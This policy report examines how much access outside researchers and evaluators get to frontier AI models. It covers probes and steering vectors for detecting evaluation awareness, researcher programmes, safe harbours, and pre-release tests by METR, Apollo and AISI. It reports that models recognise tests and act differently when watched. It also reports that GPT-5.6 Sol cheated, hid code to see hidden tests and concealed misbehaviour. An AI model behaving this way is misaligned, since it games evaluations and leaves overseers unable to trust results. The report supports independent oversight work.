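Astra uses a "looped Transformer", a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes a word. OpenAI is confident that this design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts were more worried about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. A right to read the raw reasoning would be less useful if future models wrote less of it.

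The same limit affects OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on simulated coding tasks. OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes stated awareness a less likely explanation for Astra's advantage, but it doesn't account for awareness that neither model stated.

### How probes and steering vectors work

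To look for unstated awareness, testers can build a probe. Heidari and colleagues started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer of the model, they subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the real-user prompt. They averaged the 16 differences into a vector v and divided it by its own length, which gives a direction, v̂. The score of any new prompt with activations a is then

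s = a · v̂

A low score means that the activations look more like those for an evaluator.

Suppose a model had only two activations. In one pair of prompts, they are (5, 2) for the real user and (2, 2) for the evaluator. In another pair, they are (7, 4) and (4, 4). Both differences are (3, 0), so v̂ is (1, 0) and only the first activation affects the score. A new prompt with activations (6, 9) scores 6, while one with (3, 9) scores 3 and looks more like a test. The same arithmetic applies to real models, which have thousands of activations per layer.

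The tester can also use the direction as a steering vector, adding a multiple of v̂ to the model's activations while the model produces its answer. Adding 2v̂ turns (3, 9) into (5, 9), so the later layers receive activations more like those from a conversation with a real user. The tester runs the same scenario with and without the vector and compares the behaviour. This resembles the o3 experiment, except that it can also affect awareness of the test that the model never writes down.

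Both tools depend on having found the right direction. Heidari and colleagues tested their probes on six open models by mixing real chats with questions from a test of models' honesty. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a random chat above a random test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes at some other layers did worse than guessing. The scores also barely correlated with whether the model said it was being tested (below 0.19 everywhere). That could mean that models are often aware of a test without saying so, or that the probe was measuring something else.

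A model that seems to recognise a test may only be recognising its format, because test questions look different from chats. Nayan and colleagues found this problem when they asked open models to tell tests from real use. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts (0.5 is guessing), but fell to 0.491 when some real requests were written like test questions and some tests like casual chat, so it had mostly been recognising the format. In another of their experiments, probes did better than the models' own answers and kept working after rewording that pushed those answers below chance. A tester would therefore have to show that a probe passes this kind of check before relying on it.

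Anthropic used better controls in its steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview. It built one vector each for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when watched. It suppressed each one about as strongly as it could without producing odd outputs. For comparison, it also steered with vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

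Suppressing the three awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The ordinary audits therefore seem to have understated this model's risk somewhat, but not to have missed completely different behaviour.

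The result on misuse may have another explanation: suspecting a test and suspecting a user's motives may involve overlapping activations, so a vector meant to suppress the first could make the model more trusting in general. The vectors about trains show that arbitrary steering doesn't have the same effect, but they can't rule out this explanation. Testers could check it by building a vector for general wariness, or by measuring whether the steered model also becomes more gullible in harmless tasks. Stronger steering can also disrupt a model's output. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from one model at some combinations of layer and strength.

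### What Apollo Research and AVERI asked for

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, asked companies and governments to give external evaluators much of this access. At a minimum, they want evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools and versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer internally steers a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, they want evaluators to be able to do the same through non-public interfaces called steerable endpoints. They also ask for access parity, except where the developer can show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

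Apollo has an interest in the answer because it tests models for the leading developers and would use the access it asks for. But that interest doesn't explain the evidence, because the Mythos Preview measurements come from Anthropic, which would have to provide the access, and OpenAI was a partner in the o3 experiment.

Apollo and AVERI are less convincing when they write that evaluators must assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. In Anthropic's audits, most turns showed no awareness, and suppressing it had modest effects. A more defensible claim is that a tester with black-box access cannot tell whether awareness distorted a given result. That is enough to justify deeper access for tests of deception or sabotage, where the model's beliefs about its situation matter most, but it is a weaker argument for giving testers access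 to activations in every test of ordinary chatbot answers.

Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise, which requires less from the developer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code by inspecting the requests it sends. On everyday coding tasks, the most accurate model they tested could tell the imitation from real sessions only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised tests that offered an opportunity for sabotage, partly because such situations are unusual. According to Infobae, OpenAI has also found that a setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

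The request for steerable endpoints applies only to developers that already steer their models. A developer that had never built a steering vector would not have to offer one, and might avoid steering for that reason. If an endpoint only let testers turn the developer's own vector on or off, they could repeat the developer's experiment, but they would also repeat any mistake in how the developer chose the vector. To check that choice, testers need to read activations, build their own vectors, vary the strength and run irrelevant vectors for comparison.

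## Independent researchers who have no contract with the developer

Apollo Research can ask for activations and steerable endpoints because leading developers already give it their models to test. Most academics have no such arrangement with a developer. Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a closed model answers dangerous biology questions more readily in Swahili than in English. She can buy API access, but her study consists of requests that customers are not allowed to make.

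### Terms of service and suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) criticized the terms that apply to independent researchers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and their documentation did not make clear when research was exempt. The terms let a developer close a researcher's account without justification or appeal, or even take legal action.

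Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers. They openly describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, who showed that Midjourney's model could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

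This evidence comes from the experiences of the authors and their colleagues, not from a survey, and it omits anyone whom the terms deterred from starting. Suspensions may also have been rare. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, concluded that enforcement rates seemed quite low. But even a small risk can deter an academic who needs the same account for other work. Some researchers chose milder attacks than they would have liked. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking the loss of an account.

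The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information do not break this law by using their access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who only sends prompts through an ordinary account has arguably breached only a contract, but they consider the law unclear enough to discourage research.

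### What the researcher programmes offer in 2026

The researcher's obvious next step is to apply to the developer's own programme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one. The table draws on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
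|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | API credits (no amount given) and higher rate limits |
| Who can apply | People at universities and research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Academics only |
| Review | Every three months | Monthly, with no reply to unsuccessful applicants | Monthly |
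| Models | Publicly available models | Standard public models; non-public models excluded | Gemini API models |
| Fine-tuning | No special access | Not covered | No special access |
| Helpful-only versions, classifier switch, raw reasoning, activations | None offered | None offered | None offered |
| Exemption from the usage rules | None, but researchers can appeal a suspension | None through the programme | None mentioned |

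All three programmes make ordinary access cheaper, but none gives researchers access to a non-public interface. According to one description, OpenAI's programme invites proposals on how its models work "mechanistically", but credits for public models do not let researchers inspect activations. Anthropic limits access to its non-public models to a very small number of pre-release testing partnerships.

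The credits might cover the Swahili study. Assuming each attempt costs one cent, the 30,000 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $300 per language. But nearly all of the researcher's questions would break the usage rules, and Anthropic takes action when the share of an organisation's prompts that break them reaches a threshold. Anthropic also advises research groups to share a single account, so her colleagues could lose access too.

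A $1,000 grant is far too little for long autonomous tasks. It would pay for five runs at AISI's median price of $168, and five runs without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 45%.

Anthropic offers two routes to an exemption from its usage rules. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and jailbreak specialists can apply to its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported only a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get into its programmes, but at Anthropic a connection to staff is now an official route. The Swahili researcher has no such connection, and a bounty doesn't suit a comparison that would be worth publishing even if every attack failed.

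A model may also be replaced while a researcher waits for access. If she applied to OpenAI in July 2026, it would review her proposal in September, and her credits would arrive four to six weeks after the review ended. By then, GPT-6 Astra would have replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's leading model. Anthropic will sometimes reopen a retired model at the normal price, which helps researchers repeat a test. However, Harrington and Vermeulen point out that filters can change quickly too. OpenAI's and Google's image generators, for example, at times added text to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. A difference between two tests of the same model could therefore come from a filter that nobody outside the company knew about.

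Developers are more generous to scientists who want to use their models than to those who want to test them. Anthropic's science programme offered up to $20,000 in credits, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features in July 2026 for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000.

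### A safe harbour and its limits

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The developer would also waive the terms of service that forbid such tests and, if someone else took legal action, make it known that the research was done in good faith.

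The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers, and would explain its decisions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might be bad for the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. They would have to avoid disrupting services or looking at other people's data. Their protection would depend on how they behaved, and the company could not be the sole judge of that. Meta and Anthropic kept that power in the narrower safe harbours they offered security researchers in 2024.

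Developers cannot easily tell researchers from criminals, because both send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys. Developers unwilling to let others approve researchers could offer a transparent appeals process instead.

These promises would let the Swahili researcher finish her 30,000 questions without losing her account. If the model gave more dangerous answers in Swahili, she still couldn't tell whether its refusal training or the classifier was weaker in that language. She would need the classifier switch to find out, and a safe harbour doesn't provide it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that researchers often need deeper access. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

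Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although some of the wording remained ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers against third-party claims. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not name any adopters.

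The framework is voluntary, and it fills a gap that the US Justice Department has left open. In 2022, the department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. (The EU's Code of Practice also limits retaliation against outside evaluators.)

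### The failed copyright exemption and the flaw disclosure proposal

Some researchers asked the US government for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for research on the trustworthiness of AI, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. Section 1201 forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years.

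The Copyright Office announced the refusal in October 2024. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that section 1201 itself is likely to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works. Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that Shira Perlmutter, who led the office, concluded that an exemption would not help the researchers because their problems came from the companies' control of their own platforms. She acknowledged that the trustworthiness of AI mattered and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

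The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round of petitions in June 2026. But even if the law stopped treating a jailbreak as circumvention, a developer could still close the account used for it. A researcher who wants that account restored needs either a promise from the developer or a law that requires the developer to restore it.

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by a larger group that included Longpre, addressed what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection at each developer, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. A jailbreak found in one company's model may work on others. If the Swahili attack worked on three companies' models, a single report could reach all three companies. The proposal would make her findings more useful but, like the safe harbour, would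 not give her the classifier switch.

### Calls for a mandate in the United States

In the United States, some respondents to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, called for a legal duty to provide access. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) records several of these calls. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted the government to mandate access to the technical infrastructure, with different levels of visibility. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also recommended mandated researcher access, but with the provider's consent, which could allow the developer to refuse.

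One commenter wanted auditors to have as much access as a criminal who had stolen the model. The commenter also pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds teams in the city's major banks. Some developers have since agreed to host embedded evaluators in a similar way, but this arrangement would do little for the Swahili researcher. The research organisation GovAI proposed an option that would suit her better, a secure research API with tiers based on trust, much like the one Bucknall and Trager recommended.

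NTIA accepted that the depth of access should depend on the question being studied. It identified legal risks to researchers, security risks to developers and privacy risks to people whose data might be exposed. It concluded that someone would have to vet researchers before giving them access to certain components, but its discussion of access does not propose a specific legal duty.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

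The EU already requires companies in another industry to give researchers access. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data about the risks these services pose to society apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it for their project. If it approves the application, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

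A legal right to data can take years to become useful, even when the data is already public. The Act applied in full from February 2024, but the detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect only in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers access to public data without requiring a regulator to vet them first. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this kind of access.

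The Act's vetting procedure would suit the Swahili researcher, because a regulator, rather than the developer, would judge her project. The access the Act provides is less useful to her, because it covers records a platform already holds, and a model's answer to a new question does not exist until someone runs the model. She needs permission to run experiments on the developer's computers, and perhaps to change the system during them.

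A leak of platform data usually harms mainly the people it describes, while misuse of a helpful-only model could harm people with no connection to the service. A regulator approving access to such a model would have to consider what the researcher might produce with it, as well as whether she can keep data safe.

The Act fits AI companies better when researchers want to study how people use chatbots. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared no information about usage trends. They thought Article 40 could apply when a very large platform builds a model into its service. Two civil society groups had already asked Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot assistant. Chat logs would need stronger privacy protection than most social media posts, because people expect these conversations to stay private.

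In social media research, data that outsiders collected themselves proved more accurate and up to date than what platforms supplied through research APIs. A researcher with a special endpoint would likewise need an ordinary account to check that the model she was testing behaved like the one the public used.

### Who should have a right of access

Developers choose external testers who suit their own priorities, so the testing can miss weaknesses. Harrington and Vermeulen recount that OpenAI acknowledged the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Independent researchers later found that some safeguards failed in languages with little training data. A general right of access would let more people look for weaknesses that nobody inside the company had thought of.

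At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere also supplied models through special interfaces for a large public red-teaming event. The interfaces had high rate limits, and users were not banned for inappropriate prompts. But the organisers controlled the laptops, so the event doesn't show that developers could safely give the same access to people working at home.

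Opponents of a general right to access have a strong case on helpful-only models. If anyone with a university email address could use one, a criminal would only need to enrol or steal a password. Their case is weaker for the public version of a model, which anyone can already buy, but developers suspend accounts to stop attackers, so they need to know whom they are exempting. A reasonable law could give a broad group of identified researchers protected access to the public system and stable versions, and require closer vetting for deeper access.

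Universities know their own staff and can discipline them, so they could plausibly vet applicants. But Longpre and colleagues propose holding each university responsible for misuse of its API keys, which gives universities a reason to turn down the most alarming projects. Vetting by universities could also exclude independent artists such as Southen. A regulator could judge applicants from outside academia, but it would need technical staff and a lot of time. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week for $1,000 in credits to use public models.

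The cost would also be considerable. OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits to the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that distributes computing power and model access to researchers. That would pay for 1,250 grants of $1,000, but only about 25 studies with 300 runs each at AISI's median price. Anthropic gave credits too, but not for research on model safety. As long as developers pay voluntarily, they can decide which research to fund.

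If taxpayers paid the commercial price for researchers' access, developers would earn money from being tested. A law could instead require the largest developers to supply a fixed amount of free access each year and let an independent body distribute it. Access would need a limit because every run uses computing power and researchers would have no reason to use free runs sparingly.

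## Contracted evaluators and government institutes before release

METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some closed models before public release. Developers grant this access voluntarily, under separately negotiated agreements. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, by January 2026 the four organisations had collectively received API access, the chain of thought, helpful-only versions of models, a few internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances about specific claims.

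OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also uses them but usually doesn't name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have used them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of a Chinese model before its release. Governments publish little about their own tests. AISI is the main exception, so more is known about its access than about CAISI's.

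### Seven evaluations from 2025 and 2026

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much access a contracted evaluator can now get. METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards. OpenAI also provided the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its coding tool Codex and answers to a questionnaire about risk, and told METR about incidents inside the company. In 2025, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), that review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

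Some evaluators have had only days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

| Evaluation | Version and safeguards | Raw reasoning | Time | Information and publication |
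|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | — | Yes | — | OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | — | Yes | — | OpenAI gave assurances and had to approve the report |
| Apollo and UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | — | — | Less than a week | — |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Final and "railfree" versions | Yes | — | OpenAI shared questionnaire answers and incidents, and had to approve the report |
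| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Near-final version | Yes, for two days | Three days | — |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Cyber safeguards off | Yes | — | AISI published its own study |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | — | — | Four business days, five agreed | SecureBio published its testing conditions |

(A dash means unknown, not none.)

The table is not a fair sample of the industry, because six of the seven cases involve OpenAI and evaluators who publish their conditions may have better conditions than those who don't. But it shows that an evaluator can have deep access and almost no time to use it, as Apollo did with Astra.

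Deep access doesn't guarantee a clear result either. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Its main conclusion was still that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

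### OpenAI's assurances to METR

An evaluator cannot learn everything it needs by sending requests to a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer METR's new assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI's attestation about its internal results, mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, was part of the same evaluation.

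METR published a fuller summary of such assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that it tested later in 2025. According to METR, OpenAI said that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
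- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company

METR's reasoning relied on these statements. It measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and extrapolated to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that models at that level would still be very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control. But if OpenAI had known a way to make the model perform several times better, METR's starting figure would have been far too low.

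METR assumed the assurances were true and did not verify them. With deeper access, it could have checked some of them. Fine-tuning might have revealed suppressed abilities, training records might have shown whether OpenAI had penalised certain kinds of reasoning, and the full internal results would have allowed a direct comparison with METR's. It is harder to check whether anyone at the company knows a better technique, because that requires interviews with staff who are free to answer.

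The wording also limits how much an assurance tells the reader. A company can truthfully deny knowing of evidence that "directly contradicts" a finding even if it has results that make the finding less likely, or has never run the test that would contradict it. An assurance is still better than silence because it commits the company to a specific claim that someone may later show to be false.

The Sol evaluation raised a question that even a longer checklist could not settle. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR writes that a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. (Embedded evaluators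 could have such access.)

### From tests to audits

Brundage and colleagues propose what they call frontier AI auditing, which goes beyond testing models. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare practices across the whole company with relevant standards. These practices include how the company protects its models from theft and uses unreleased models internally.

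The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's unverified statements. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

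Their main warning about trusting a company's own word comes from aviation. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. AI developers have even more freedom because they decide which outside tests to allow.

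Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with a public-interest body to set standards and discipline bad auditors. They argue that most governments cannot hire enough experts or adapt quickly enough to do it themselves. But the UK, at least, has hired many experts. The paper's own figures include AISI's report of more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with about 21 to 50 employees at METR and about 15 to 20 at Apollo. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would gain from a larger market for private audits.

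### What a few days rule out

Suppose an evaluator has four business days with a model. It spends one day connecting its tests to the developer's API, two running them and one reading the transcripts. If a fault ruins the run on the third day, the evaluator has no time to repeat it. The EU Code's 20 business days would be enough for five such cycles.

Brundage and colleagues list many faults that could ruin a test run. Some API bugs appear only after hours of testing, and very large models may time out. A developer whose servers are overloaded may also switch to a weaker or compressed version of the model without telling anyone.

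Evaluators also need time to adapt their tests to a new model. In short windows they mostly fall back on existing tools and public benchmarks, according to Charnock and colleagues. Those may not be enough for a model like Sol, which in some tasks hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator with more time could reword the tasks and run them again. But more time might not have produced a firm estimate of Sol's time horizon, since METR doesn't blame a lack of time and its tasks cannot reliably measure very long time horizons.

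A reassuring result from a short test is particularly hard to interpret. Apollo was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect the model's awareness of being tested, and it had a similar concern about Astra a year later. To investigate, an evaluator would have to build more realistic scenarios or edit the model's reasoning, both of which are hard to do in a few days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment to fit the time it had.

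Starting early also makes it harder to test the version the public will get, because the developer may keep changing the model. The final version is usually ready only shortly before launch. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. He told NPR he expects the problem to get worse.

Giving evaluators an early version to prepare on and the final version to test would solve much of this. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR staff read through many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven flawed tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This did not change METR's conclusion about risk, but a correction of that size could do so for a more capable model.

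### Access, money and the right to publish

Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they avoid saying as a result.

METR is unusually open about the terms of its Sol evaluation. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information. It says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

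An evaluator that receives more confidential information can reach better conclusions, but the developer can then block more of its report. A law that required developers to share internal results could worsen this problem unless it also protected the right to publish conclusions drawn from them.

Money is another source of dependence. Philanthropists and AI companies together fund most evaluators. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues point to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavourable audit could have cost Andersen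 far more than the audit fee.

Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer for income. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment. But a fund run by the developers' own industry body would still give them some influence over who gets hired, and evaluators would still need each developer's permission to test its models.

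METR shares its offices with some employees of AI companies, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do this work have probably had contact with the industry. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few competent evaluators.

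Evaluators can be reluctant to discuss their access. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, drew comments from people who work with these organisations. One, who develops METR's methods, could not remember exactly what METR's policy allowed staff to reveal. Another defended silence, saying that disclosure would lead other groups to ask the developer for the same access, which might make the developer less willing to grant it. A critic objected that evaluators were making the companies' arguments for them. These are informal remarks, not official positions, but they show how dependence on a developer can discourage evaluators from speaking up without any threat from the developer.

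None of these accounts documents an evaluator softening a finding, and METR's report on Sol is critical. METR reported that it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and that Sol concealed misbehaviour. It is harder to detect when an evaluator avoids proposing a test because the developer might object.

### Why developers limit access

Developers see outside testing as a supplement to their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' internal teams usually assess a model's dangerous abilities first and then its safeguards, and outside evaluators can support both stages. On this view, it may be enough to give an evaluator a narrow question and a week to answer it.

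Charnock and colleagues describe the drawbacks of giving evaluators deeper access. It could expose trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company staff also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often when they are busiest.

The security concern is a good reason to control how evaluators use a model and what they publish, and METR agrees that developers should be able to check reports for confidential material. But the concern is a weaker reason to limit access to four days, because an evaluator who can't be trusted with a model for 20 days shouldn't have access for four days either. A single contact person and standard contract terms would reduce the demands on staff.

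Release dates are probably the main obstacle. A developer that delays a launch for testing may lose customers to a rival that tests less, even if both would prefer more thorough testing. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that developers who take part in auditing may be at a disadvantage if others don't. A legal minimum for all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. This is a better argument for a mandate than the claim that developers act in bad faith.

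### AEF-1 and access parity

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on a standard, AEF-1, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI founded in December 2025. The conditions include enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. AEF-1 also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

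SecureBio's disclosure about Astra shows both the use and the limits of the standard. Because SecureBio published its answers, NPR's audience could learn that SecureBio had four business days instead of 20, and readers could discount the results accordingly. But the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time, and if SecureBio had refused to work under those conditions, OpenAI could have released Astra without its assessment.

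Access parity instead addresses the depth of access. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking leading companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. The signatories also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

*Model access for third-parties* lists five gaps between insiders' and outsiders' access to models. A company may never release its best model, or may use it internally for months first. Its safeguards may apply only to outsiders. High prices and rate limits may keep outsiders from running enough tests, and they may lack access to techniques such as fine-tuning. The post is mainly about using models to speed up safety research, but the same gaps affect testing. One commenter reported that Apollo could not use Anthropic's Fable without the strict classifiers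 that block some AI research. The commenter from METR thought such safeguards would seriously weaken METR's ability to measure how well a model does AI research.

Even if evaluators had the same access to a model as the developer's internal teams, those teams would still have more people, more computing power and often months of experience with earlier versions. Some tests also call for an ordinary user's access rather than parity with staff. An evaluator checking whether a company detects and bans people who misuse its products needs an ordinary account that nobody at the company recognises, plus a safe harbour.

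Without enforcement, both remedies depend on the developer's consent. Evaluators can publish how far their conditions fell short of AEF-1, but they cannot make the developer improve them. They also have no reliable way to check parity, because only the developer knows which versions, tools and techniques its own staff used. Someone would need the power to inspect the developer's records and penalize the developer for any gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. He thinks the law should also specify how extensive the evaluations must be.

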